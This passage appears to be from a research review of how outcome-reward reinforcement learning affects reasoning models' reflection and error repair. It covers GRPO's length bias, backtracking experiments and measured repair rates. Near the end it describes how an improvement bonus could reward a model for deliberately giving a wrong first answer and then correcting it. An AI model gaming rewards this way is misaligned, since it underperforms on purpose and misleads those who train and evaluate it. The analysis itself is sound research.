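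Starting scores that understate a model's ability are mainly a problem for the replications, most of which use Qwen2.5. R1-Zero's base model, V3-Base, behaved more like a pure text predictor. Without a prompt it usually continued the question instead of answering it, and R1-Zero's prompt made it answer more often. Its starting score of 15.6% on AIME is therefore less likely to understate its ability.

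### Whether R1-Zero's reflection made it more accurate

In an appendix to the March paper, Liu and colleagues also compared V3-Base with R1-Zero on the same 500 questions. Training turned most of the wrong responses into right ones. R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base and wrote far longer responses. The table gives the average length in characters, excluding responses cut off by the length limit. "Unformatted" responses did not present an answer in the required form.

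| Type of response | V3-Base | R1-Zero | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0-fold |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9-fold |
| Unformatted | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9-fold |

Liu and colleagues took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts. They sampled 100 responses to each question and compared the accuracy of those with and without self-reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate. They conclude that self-reflection does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, but add that it might still have helped during training by making the model explore more.

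This result is weaker evidence against reflection than it may seem. R1-Zero solves about 96% of a similar set of MATH problems, so on many questions, responses with and without reflection may both have been right nearly every time, leaving little room for a difference. Reflective responses may also start from worse drafts, as the previous section explained, in which case equal accuracy could mean that reflection made up for them. Differences between the drafts would also make it hard to interpret a finding that reflective responses were more accurate. Only an experiment that keeps the draft fixed, or forces the model to stop, can show what effect reflection had.

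### Length without better reasoning

R1-Zero's responses grew throughout training, and DeepSeek treats this as a sign that the model was learning to use more thinking time. Liu and colleagues offer two other explanations, one based on the reward and one on the algorithm.

#### The effect of a reward for format

The pilot study used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues also used. The reward was 0 if a program could not read the answer, 0.1 if the answer was readable but wrong, and 1 if it was right. For the first 88 steps, the model mostly learned to get the 0.1 by finishing within the length limit and putting its answer in the right place. Long, wrong responses became rarer, so the average length fell. After that, the model increased its reward by trying more combinations of numbers, and the average length rose steeply.

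Liu, Chen and colleagues report that the later growth in response length in their run came from additional retries. Retrying after a failed attempt is a form of error recovery, so the run supports the view that the reward made an existing habit more common and more useful. The reward also produced more superficial reflection as a side effect, which lengthened the responses further. In the original version of the post, they go further than their run supports, attributing the growth in length to the model optimising a well-designed rule-based reward and denying that the emergence of self-reflection caused it.

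A run on mathematics problems gives a clearer reason not to use response length to measure reflection. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,000 MATH questions, its responses became shorter for about 1,700 gradient steps and then longer, but the number of reflective phrases did not follow this pattern.

#### GRPO's length bias

In the March paper, Liu and colleagues identify a bias in GRPO itself. The formula they analyse divides each rollout's contribution to the update by the rollout's length. All tokens in a rollout have the same advantage, but a token in a long rollout has less influence than one in a short rollout.

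Suppose a model answers one question four times and gets two right and two wrong. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. Two of the attempts stop after a 500-token draft, and the other two add 1,500 tokens of rechecking that doesn't change the answer.

| Rollout | Length in tokens | Advantage | GRPO weight per token | Dr. GRPO weight per token |
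|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, stops | 500 | −1 | −0.0020 | −0.0005 |
| Wrong, rechecks | 2,000 | −1 | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |
| Right, stops | 500 | +1 | +0.0020 | +0.0005 |
| Right, rechecks | 2,000 | +1 | +0.0005 | +0.0005 |

After a wrong draft, the model can stop or recheck. Both led to a wrong answer here, but GRPO discourages stopping four times as strongly as rechecking. If the two were equally likely before the update, the model is now more likely to recheck after a similar draft, even though rechecking did not fix the answer. After a right draft the effect is reversed, because GRPO rewards stopping four times as strongly as rechecking. The two effects need not cancel, because right and wrong drafts are different texts. GRPO therefore tends to make wrong responses longer and right ones shorter.

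Liu and colleagues propose a corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which makes two changes. One is to divide by a constant (1,000 in the table) instead of the length of the rollout, so every token in the example has a weight of the same size.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, which gave extra weight to questions that were very easy or very hard for the model. With 16 rollouts, a single right answer has an advantage of 3.87 with the division and 0.94 without it. When eight are right, each has an advantage of 1 with the division and 0.5 without it. A lone success counts 3.9 times as much as one of eight under GRPO, and 1.9 times as much under Dr. GRPO. Recovery probably matters most on questions with few successes, so this change also weakens a signal that might favour recovery.

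The researchers compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on MATH, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Response length rose along with the reward under both. With GRPO it kept rising even after the gains in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Accuracy on test problems was about the same, but wrong responses were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. GRPO's formula therefore caused some of the growth in length. Responses still grew longer under Dr. GRPO, so the reward itself also favoured longer answers in this experiment.

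#### Whether the bias affected R1-Zero

It is unclear whether R1-Zero's training had this bias. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, unlike the one that Liu and colleagues analyse. They also found that wrong responses were 1.67 times as long as right ones in V3-Base and 1.65 times as long in R1-Zero. A strong bias should have widened this gap. This comparison is only indirect evidence, because the questions that R1-Zero still gets wrong are harder than those that V3-Base got wrong, and the figures leave out responses that hit the length limit.

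DeepSeek chose an algorithm, GRPO, that puts less pressure on responses to stay short than PPO does. PPO penalizes drift from a reference model at every token, so the total penalty grows with the response and may limit its length. GRPO instead adds the penalty directly to the training objective, which DeepSeek lists among the differences that matter for training long responses.

The bias is more likely in the replications. Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five widely used open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it. One of these is verl, which Gandhi and colleagues used for their Countdown experiments. Their accuracy comparisons still hold because they trained both models with the same code, but the software may have caused part of the increase in length that they saw.

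### Changing the model's habits before training

R1-Zero was a single run from one base model, so it can't show what would have happened if that model had never reflected. Experiments with smaller models can test this. As the previous section described, Gandhi and colleagues raised Llama's score on Countdown to Qwen's level by first fine-tuning it on examples that included backtracking, even when those examples ended in wrong answers.

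They also did the reverse, first fine-tuning Qwen on examples with empty reasoning. Qwen then stopped using the behaviours it had shown before, and later training with an outcome reward did not bring them back. If an outcome reward could create these behaviours by itself, it should have restored them.

A larger model does not necessarily have these habits either. Llama-3.1-70B showed more of them before training than the 3-billion-parameter Llama, but it still backtracked very little. In early experiments, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither made meaningful progress on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially, and DeepSeek concluded that a base model needs enough capacity. But the larger models may also have had better habits to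 begin with, and DeepSeek's comparison does not separate the effect of habits from that of capacity.

Gandhi and colleagues saw that early in training, Qwen would assess an attempt in words, for example by writing that a product was too high. Later it tried one combination after another until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures. A count of reflective words would fall during such a change even though the model was still checking its attempts.

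#### The amount of backtracking

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied how much backtracking models were exposed to before reinforcement learning. They used small instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models and eight kinds of puzzle. The reward was 0.9 for a right answer and 0.1 for the right format, with nothing for backtracking.

Without any fine-tuning on worked examples, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved on the puzzles, but on most of them it reasoned from start to finish without backtracking. The exception was Countdown, where the model occasionally tried to correct itself, though it often redid the whole calculation instead of finding the mistake. The authors suspect it picked up this habit in pretraining. On Sudoku the average reward stayed at 0.1, the reward for perfect formatting and no right answers.

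Cai and colleagues then wrote programs to generate worked solutions to three of the puzzles. Each solution contained a set number of backtracks, in which the reasoning takes a wrong branch, returns to the last valid point and continues correctly. They fine-tuned the models on these solutions before reinforcement learning. The table gives the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Arc 1D is a puzzle in which the model must find the rule that changes one row of cells into another.

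| Backtracks per example | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| 3 (10 for Sudoku) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

Cai and colleagues found that one backtrack per example worked best for Countdown in all three models they tested. For Arc 1D, the easiest of the three puzzles, examples with no backtracking worked best, while Sudoku needed five or more backtracks. They conclude that harder problems need more backtracking in the examples.

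The Countdown column matters most for the question of emergence. All four versions trained on the same game with the same outcome reward, but their final scores were 37 points apart. Training can in principle change how much a model backtracks, so the scores should have been similar if the reward alone could teach the right amount. The starting habit therefore still mattered at the end of training, though longer training might have narrowed the gap.

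The Sudoku results are less reliable. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.0% with both one and ten backtracks, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 20.8% with one and 28.0% with ten. Cai and colleagues say that too few or too many backtracks can make training unstable, and a collapsed run gives little information about the effect of backtracking. Examples with more backtracks were also longer, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of backtracking from the effect of length.

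### What "emerged" can mean

DeepSeek claims that reflection emerged during R1-Zero's training. This could mean that training created the behaviour, made an existing behaviour more common, or made responses longer, so that they contained more of everything, including reflection.

The case that training created R1-Zero's reflection is weak, because V3-Base already reflected. DeepSeek's best evidence comes from another model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI introduced o1, the first of the current reasoning models. DeepSeek therefore argues that Qwen2-Math-7B could not have learned from such models' written reasoning. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, while its instruction-trained version scored 7.9%.

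This shows that accuracy can rise without examples from an earlier reasoning model, but not that reflection was new to the model. DeepSeek reports no count of reflections before and after training, and human-written mathematical text also contains checks and corrections. Gandhi and colleagues found enough such text on the web to build a pretraining set.

Longer responses could explain the rise in reflective words, and this explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets. DeepSeek reports a 5- to 7-fold rise in the count of these words and mentions no correction for response length. On the MATH questions that Liu and colleagues used, R1-Zero's responses were about eight times as long as V3-Base's. If DeepSeek's count is a plain total, reflective words grew slightly less than the responses did, so their share of the text did not rise. The comparison is rough, since DeepSeek and Liu's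 team may have used different questions. DeepSeek's list of reflective words also includes "but" and "however", which appear in any long piece of writing.

DeepSeek found "wait" almost absent early in training, but its use later rose sharply. Longer responses alone can't explain the rise, because a word that rare would still be rare in a response eight times as long. The rise suggests that training changed how the model reflected, although the higher length limit may have contributed.

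The evidence best fits the view that reinforcement learning amplified reflection the base model could already do. V3-Base reflected before this training, and R1-Zero did so more often. In the small-model experiments, what the model did before reinforcement learning strongly affected what it could do afterwards. Amplification can still produce responses the base model rarely managed, such as one that tries an approach, rejects it and succeeds with another after several thousand characters. In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues describe the process as turning superficial self-reflection into effective self-reflection. Their evidence is a rising reward on Countdown, but the reward would also rise if the model made fewer initial errors. Testing their claim requires measuring how often a trained model corrects its wrong drafts and how often it makes correct ones wrong.

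## How well outcome-trained models find and repair their errors

Models trained with outcome rewards reflect at length, but most of this reflection doesn't change the answer. On competition mathematics, the text that reasoning models write after their first candidate answer raises accuracy by one to four points. The gain may be small partly because the models had few errors left to repair, so it doesn't by itself show that they recover badly.

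### Noticing errors in a finished solution

An outcome reward can teach a model to locate errors when its task is to judge a solution. Fan and colleagues gave a model a mathematics problem and a finished solution split into numbered paragraphs. The model wrote out its reasoning, labelled each paragraph right or wrong, and gave a verdict on the final answer. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, regardless of the paragraph labels. Since GRPO credits every token in a response equally, training also reinforced the reasoning and labels that accompanied a correct verdict.

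They trained on 3,200 solutions labeled only by whether the final answer was right. On ProcessBench, the error-finding test from the first section, the version of Qwen3-4B that writes long reasoning reached 85.2, and the ordinary instruction-tuned version rose from 63.8 to 77.7. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model trained on step labels scored 78.3. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, used as judges without extra training, scored about 79, and OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9.

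The improvement depended on written reasoning. When the researchers had the instruction-tuned model output only the labels and the verdict, its ProcessBench score rose only 0.7 points, from 47.5 to 48.2. Two annotators also checked the instruction-tuned judge's work on 60 solutions and found that it had correctly located the first error in 47 and correctly explained the error in 38 of those 47.

Fan and colleagues explain the result with a lower bound on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the individual steps:

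I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

Z is the reasoning, Y the true labels of the steps, D the true verdict, and R what the model has taken from the solution before it starts to reason. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning. The second measures how often the judge is wrong, and the third is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain if every step label were known. Suppose half the solutions are wrong and the model can't tell which before reasoning, so the first term is 1 bit. If the judge errs 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the step labels determine the verdict, the third is zero, and the reasoning must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

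A judge's reasoning could satisfy the bound by establishing only that a solution contains an error, without identifying the wrong step. Something like this happened with an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose verdicts improved quickly while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut for predicting whether a solution was wrong. A version of the same model first trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses improved on both measures together.

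The gains were smaller on AgentProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong action when a model uses tools or searches for information over several turns. Accuracy rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, from 42.5% to 45.0% for the instruction-tuned version, and from 41.5% to 46.0% for Qwen3-8B. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively. In these cases no single step is clearly invalid, which makes the third term of the bound larger. If that term were 0.4 bits in the example above, the guaranteed information would fall from 0.53 bits to 0.13.

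Judging a finished solution is easier in some respects than catching an error while writing one, because the judge is given the whole solution and the task of finding errors. A model solving a problem has to choose when to check its work, and whatever caused an error may also cause the model to miss it when checking. A comparison by Fan and colleagues suggests that the two skills are also separate in training. They took the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B and trained one copy with ordinary reinforcement learning to solve problems, rewarding right answers. The table compares the copies on two 2026 mathematics competitions, AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), and on ProcessBench.

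| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.3 | 36.4 | 63.8 |
| After training to solve | 55.8 | 33.3 | 62.8 |
| After training to judge | 53.3 | 31.8 | 77.7 |

Training the model to solve problems did not make it better at locating errors, but this is the weaker finding because the training barely improved its solving either. A run that raised accuracy as much as R1-Zero's might also have improved error location. Training the model to judge solutions made it much better at finding errors in other solutions, but it got no more of its own answers right. This second finding bears more directly on recovery.

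### Repairing a wrong first answer

Kang and colleagues measured what models do after they reach a first candidate answer. They collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. The sets ranged from MATH500, where the best models score above 95%, to the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. They treated the text between two successive candidate answers as one reflection and compared the two answers.

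In every model, over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and corrective reflections mostly made up less than 2%. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models reflected least where they made the most errors. MiMo-7B-RL, for instance, averaged 5.8 candidate answers per rollout on MATH500 and 3.5 on AIME 2025.

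The 90% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is. Kang and colleagues instructed the extracting model to record every restatement of an answer. If a model solving the baker problem writes 18, corrects it to 19 and then repeats 19 three more times, the rollout contains four reflections, and three of them are confirmatory. The model repaired its only error, but only a quarter of its reflections are corrective. Comparing the first candidate with the final answer avoids this problem.

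#### Few repairs or few errors

Corrective reflection would also be rare if the models had few wrong answers left to correct. Kang and colleagues' accuracy figures for each dataset provide a check. The last two columns of the table below show how much the number of wrong answers fell between the first candidate and the final answer, as a share of the wrong first candidates. These are net figures, so right answers that the model spoiled count against its repairs. Developers trained the first four models with reinforcement learning and the last four by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's responses.

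| Model | First answer right, average (%) | Final answer right, average (%) | Errors removed, AIME 2025 | Errors removed, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8 | 81.2 | 8% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3 | 82.4 | 10% | 33% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 8% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 3% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5 | 64.4 | 2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3 | 65.1 | 2% | 29% |
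| Qwen3-8B | 81.2 | 84.7 | 9% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8 | 81.4 | 8% | 34% |

On MATH500, reflection removed between 29% and 67% of the models' errors, so the small gain there is mostly due to how few errors they made. On AIME 2025, between 14% and 67% of first answers were wrong and reflection removed at most a tenth of those errors, so weak recovery better explains the small gain on these harder questions. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the most accurate of the eight models, gave about 136 wrong first answers in 960 rollouts on AIME 2025 and about 132 wrong final answers.

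The MATH500 figures are less certain than they look. Human reviewers rejected about 6% of the candidate answers they checked, and for most of the models only 5 to 9% of first answers on MATH500 were wrong. Some of the apparent repairs may therefore be cases where the extractor mistook an intermediate value for an answer. The figures also rest on small counts, and DeepSeek-R1-0528's 67% is a fall from 24 wrong answers to 8.

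The reinforcement-trained models did not consistently repair more errors than the distilled ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the distilled models learned from the responses of models trained with reinforcement learning.

#### The effect of cutting reflection off

Comparing first and final answers within a rollout doesn't show what the model would have answered if it had stopped at the first. To test this on Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise sentences containing a candidate answer, and ended the reasoning as soon as the first one appeared. In a related check, they cut other rollouts at a candidate answer and had the model finish. It gave a different answer in fewer than 0.5% of cases, which suggests that the cut itself rarely changes the answer.

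Stopping at the first candidate saved 29.9% of the tokens and reduced average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. A second small model then read each question and predicted whether reflection was likely to correct anything. Allowing three candidates for the questions it flagged saved 24.5% of the tokens and reduced accuracy by 2.9 points.

Stopping at the first candidate raised the average error rate by a quarter, from 15.3% to 19.1%, and more than doubled it on MATH500, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Kang and colleagues describe the loss as modest, but it looks larger as a relative increase in errors. Reflection therefore removed about 54% of the errors on MATH500 and 17% on AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 figure is higher than the 9% in the table, possibly because the detector sometimes stopped the model before it had reached a real answer. Even so, reflection removed a larger share of the errors on easy questions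 than on hard ones.

#### What training changes

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. Both had already learned to reason at length by imitating other models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, MiroMind-M1, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the accuracy gained from reflection by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Almost all of the improvement came from better first answers. The models may still have become slightly better at repair, because reflection added about as much accuracy as before even though fewer first answers were wrong.

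*Confident First, Reflective Second* (October 2026), a paper on models that answer questions about videos, reports the opposite. Reflection lowered accuracy before training and raised it after reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, while the accuracy of first answers stayed flat. The paper explains this with the same arithmetic as the earlier formula for the gain from checking. If the model repairs wrong drafts at rate c and spoils right ones at rate h, a right first answer raises the expected reward by only 1 − c − h.

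The two results may be compatible. On hard mathematics problems c is a few per cent, so the reward for a right first answer is nearly undiminished, which favours improving first answers. In the video models, reflection initially did harm by spoiling right answers, and training could have improved results considerably by teaching the models to stop doing this.

Fine-tuning on examples of repair did not help either. Kang and colleagues took 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a rollout that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on five mixtures of these rollouts, in which the share of corrective ones ranged from 0% to 100%. The chance that a right candidate would follow a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend, and accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points.

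Fine-tuning on more reflection raised accuracy. Kang and colleagues truncated correct rollouts at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and made the datasets equal in tokens. Averaged over the same two models, accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the longest versions than on the shortest, although the longest set covered only half as many questions. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. The researchers suggest that reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. When the rollouts came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-8B, better first answers accounted for 2.65 of 3.8 points, so reflection contributed more.

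### Repair when the model knows something is wrong

A model may fail to recover because it never noticed the error, or because it noticed and couldn't fix it. Some experiments separate these two causes by telling the model that its answer is wrong or prompting it to look again.

Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *EDGE-GRPO*, collected wrong answers from models of two sizes, including base models and models trained with reinforcement learning. After each wrong answer they added one of four prompts, such as "Wait!" or "Something is wrong here", and had the model continue. Most models then reached the right answer less than 5% of the time. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better, but none exceeded 10%.

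The prompts in this test suggest that there is an error but not where it is. The test is also a harsh one for repair because the researchers kept only wrong answers, which selected the questions that each model found hardest. A fresh attempt at the same questions would also fail often, so the useful comparison is between continuing a wrong solution and starting again. The test doesn't measure what the prompts would do to right answers. "Something is wrong here" is true of every answer in this set, but a user who doesn't know the answer couldn't rely on that.

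*FoE* inserted a prompt signalling an error that Qwen3-8B had made early in its response. While the model was still working on its first solution, it truly corrected the error in 67.1% of cases, and in 32.4% it made a superficial change but kept the same faulty logic, which the paper calls fake correction. In later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, leaving true corrections at under 5%. An early error thus becomes much harder to repair once the model has built a complete solution on it, even when a prompt alerts the model to the error.

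The paper explains this by tracing errors back to the earlier errors that caused them, forming trees that each start from a root error. When the researchers corrected only the later errors in a tree, the root error kept causing new ones. Correcting the root error slowed the appearance of new errors, even after it had already caused others. In the baker problem, the root error is 54, and redoing the division without correcting it never gives 19. A check that starts from the last line will usually find a consequence of the root error before the root error itself.

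The same pattern appears outside mathematics. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight leading models of early 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions for a psychological test. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and had to differ from published questions. The researchers then told the models which questions had failed, and the models explained the failures, wrote themselves advice and tried again.

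After the models retried their failures, the share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Some gain was inevitable because the models kept their successes. Of 120 failures that Weatherhead and colleagues had sorted by type, 97 led to a second attempt that failed in the same way. For example, a model might explain that it had copied a known question and then copy another. The researchers conclude that most of the gain came from chance, and they found no advantage for models marketed as reasoning models. However, language models did the scoring, and they agreed only moderately with human raters.

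### Leaving right answers alone

Reflection also changes right answers to wrong ones, and in one outcome-trained model it did so more often than it corrected wrong answers. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to reproduce R1-Zero-style training. The team read the rollouts and found what it calls the "Oops Moment", in which the model reaches a right answer, reflects unnecessarily and changes it to a wrong one. In one rollout, the model reached the right answer, 11, then re-examined the problem and ended with 17.

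In *FIPO*, slides from a Peking University seminar, Yang (2026) reports that reflection corrected an error in about 1% of all rollouts and changed a right answer to a wrong one in nearly 3%. Identifying these cases took about 40,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, with a language model voting on each rollout and a second model verifying the results.

Reflection therefore lowered this model's accuracy by about two points. The slides don't give the share of drafts that were right, but if it was half, the model corrected 2% of its wrong drafts and made 6% of its right ones wrong. An outcome reward should gradually discourage reflection that does more harm than good, so the imbalance could have shrunk during training, but a single pair of rates for the whole run can't show whether it did. The rates also depend on language models' judgments of what counts as a correction, and Kou and colleagues found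 such judgments unreliable in their own tests.

The finished models that Kang and colleagues tested did better. Averaged over the five datasets, all eight were more accurate in their final answers than in their first candidate answers. Accuracy fell in three of the 40 combinations of model and dataset and stayed level in two. A model partway through training may change more correct answers to wrong ones than a finished model does, and developers also choose which models to release.

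*FoE* comes closer to Qwen Pilot's result, although it covers mainly distilled models. It compares each model's first complete solution with its later ones on AIME 2025 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, solutions changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The shares were 13.0% and 7.1% for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, and 21.2% and 0.9% for a distilled Llama model on GPQA.

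These percentages leave out every case in which the first and later solutions were both right. The paper treats them as the chance that a right first solution goes wrong, but the actual chance is lower, since most right solutions probably stayed right. The paper also says that wrong first solutions stayed wrong in 75 to 83% of cases. Counting only the cases that began with a wrong solution, the figure is 92 to 99%, so repair was rarer than the paper's figure suggests.

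The two studies also report conflicting results for the same model on the same questions. On AIME 2025, Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B gained 2.9 points after its first candidate answer, while *FoE* found that its later solutions did more harm than good. The studies may be measuring different things. A model can write a wrong second solution and still give the correct answer from its first. A first complete solution may also contain several candidate answers, so a repair that Kang and colleagues attribute to reflection might count in *FoE* as part of the first solution.

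*Know When to Stop* avoids this ambiguity by defining "answer drift" as a wrong final answer when an earlier candidate was right. The definition excludes responses that left the right answer but ended on it, and includes those that passed through several wrong answers after the right one.

### Repairs before the first answer

Figures based on candidate answers miss any correction a model makes before its first candidate, and most of the text comes before that point. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 11,823 tokens before its first candidate and 3,558 after it.

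The 7.7-point rise in first-answer accuracy after reinforcement learning could mean that the model made fewer errors, or that it repaired more of them before giving that answer. The paper's title, *First Try Matters*, suggests fewer errors, but the "first try" may already contain several attempts.

The best evidence about this earlier text comes from *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and saved copies of the models every 50 steps. GPT-4o read more than a million responses and marked those in which the model abandoned one strategy for another, whether or not it had reached an answer. About 6.3% contained such a shift. Shifts did not become more common with training, and responses with one were usually less accurate.

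The training runs were too weak to show much about which habits outcome rewards can teach. Over 950 steps, the smallest model improved only from 31% to 35% on MATH500, and it scored almost nothing on the puzzles before or after training. The researchers also counted shifts conservatively, recording none when the response lacked certain cue words or when GPT-4o was unsure.

### Reflection on hard questions

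In EDGE-GRPO, Zhang and colleagues analyzed spontaneous reflection and found that responses containing phrases such as "check again" were much less accurate than the model's responses overall. This was true both of base models, whose reflection Liu, Chen and colleagues had already called superficial, and of models trained with reinforcement learning. However, reflective responses may start from worse drafts, and the analysis does not account for this.

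Two results were exceptions. In two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, reflection was frequent and was associated with higher accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 long worked examples, some of which included reflection, and the accuracy of its reflective responses rose to about the model's overall level. In both cases, the models may have learned to reflect better, or they may have learned to reflect on every question, including easy ones. If they reflected on every question, the accuracy of reflective responses would match overall accuracy even if reflection never helped.

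Kang and colleagues' figures show that most models reflected more after their first answer on easier questions, so difficulty does not bias every measure in the same direction. Counts of words and strategy shifts probably make reflection look worse than it is, because they select responses in which the model was struggling. Counts of candidate answers include many repetitions of answers that were never in doubt.

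An experiment that assigns reflection to responses avoids the problem. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had models answer a question, then prompted them with "Wait, we need to reconsider". They sorted the answers by how uncertain the model had been about each token, regardless of whether the answer was right. Reconsidering improved accuracy when uncertainty was high, by 8.4 points on MATH500. Shifts in reasoning that the same models made on their own did not reliably help, even under high uncertainty. The models could therefore benefit from reconsidering, but they did not do it at the right moments on their own.

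### Evidence on stronger models

Most of these measurements come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, or from models released in 2025. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the strongest model in Kang and colleagues' study and made the fewest errors in its first answers. Yet on AIME 2025 it repaired a smaller share of its errors than most of the weaker models. This fits the earlier suggestion that the errors that survive training are the hardest to detect. However, this result comes from one dataset, and on MATH500 the same model was among the best at repair.

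Stav and colleagues measured a 25% repair rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most recent figure for a leading commercial model. This is well above the rates Zhang and colleagues found, but the two tests used different questions and prompts, and Gemini's questions were multiple-choice, so few alternatives remained once an answer was rejected.

Researchers can't easily repeat Kang and colleagues' analysis on the strongest commercial models because it requires the full text of the reasoning, and the companies that sell these models generally show users only a summary. Researchers can still ask these models for a second answer, but that doesn't show when a model would check its first answer unprompted.

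## Rewards for improving on a first answer

A model can be asked for a second answer during training as well as in testing. It answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again, and its reward depends partly on how the second answer compares with the first. This recovery-aware reward does not require a model to score individual steps, because a program that can check one answer can check both.

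### What an improvement bonus pays for

Let r1 be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r2 be the same for the second answer. An outcome reward for the exchange is simply r2. An improvement bonus adds a multiple, a, of the change between the two:

reward = r2 + a(r2 − r1)

| First answer | Second answer | r2 | Reward with a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
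| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −10 |

If P1 and P2 are the model's accuracies on the two answers, then the average of r1 is P1 and the average of r2 is P2. The expected reward is therefore

(1 + a)P2 − aP1

P1 has a negative weight, so the reward rises when the second answer gets better and also when the first gets worse. As with the crude bonus in the baker problem, a model could earn more reward by answering wrongly on purpose and then correcting itself. With a = 10 and P2 fixed at 64%, lowering P1 from 60% to zero would raise the expected reward from 1.04 to 7.04.

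*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that a developer can add rewards for progress without changing which behaviour is best, provided that each added reward equals the change in a score attached to the current state. The improvement bonus, a(r2 − r1), resembles such a reward, with a times the correctness of the latest answer as the score. But it omits the reward that the theorem requires for going from no answer to a first one. Including that reward, a × r1, would make the total (1 + a)r2, which doesn't depend on r1. (The full theorem also subtracts the final score at the end, which leaves r2 alone.) Because the bonus omits this reward, the theorem doesn't rule out the bonus changing which behaviour is best.

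A developer can also avoid the problem by applying the bonus only to the tokens of the second answer, so that it does not reinforce wrong first answers.

### Why plain two-turn training stopped correcting

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind made the first clear comparison in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Gemini models to answer twice. After the first answer, they told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error. They gave the same instruction for right and wrong answers, so the model had to judge for itself whether its first answer was wrong.

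Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash became less accurate when it revised its answers. On 500 problems from MATH, it got 52.6% right on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%.

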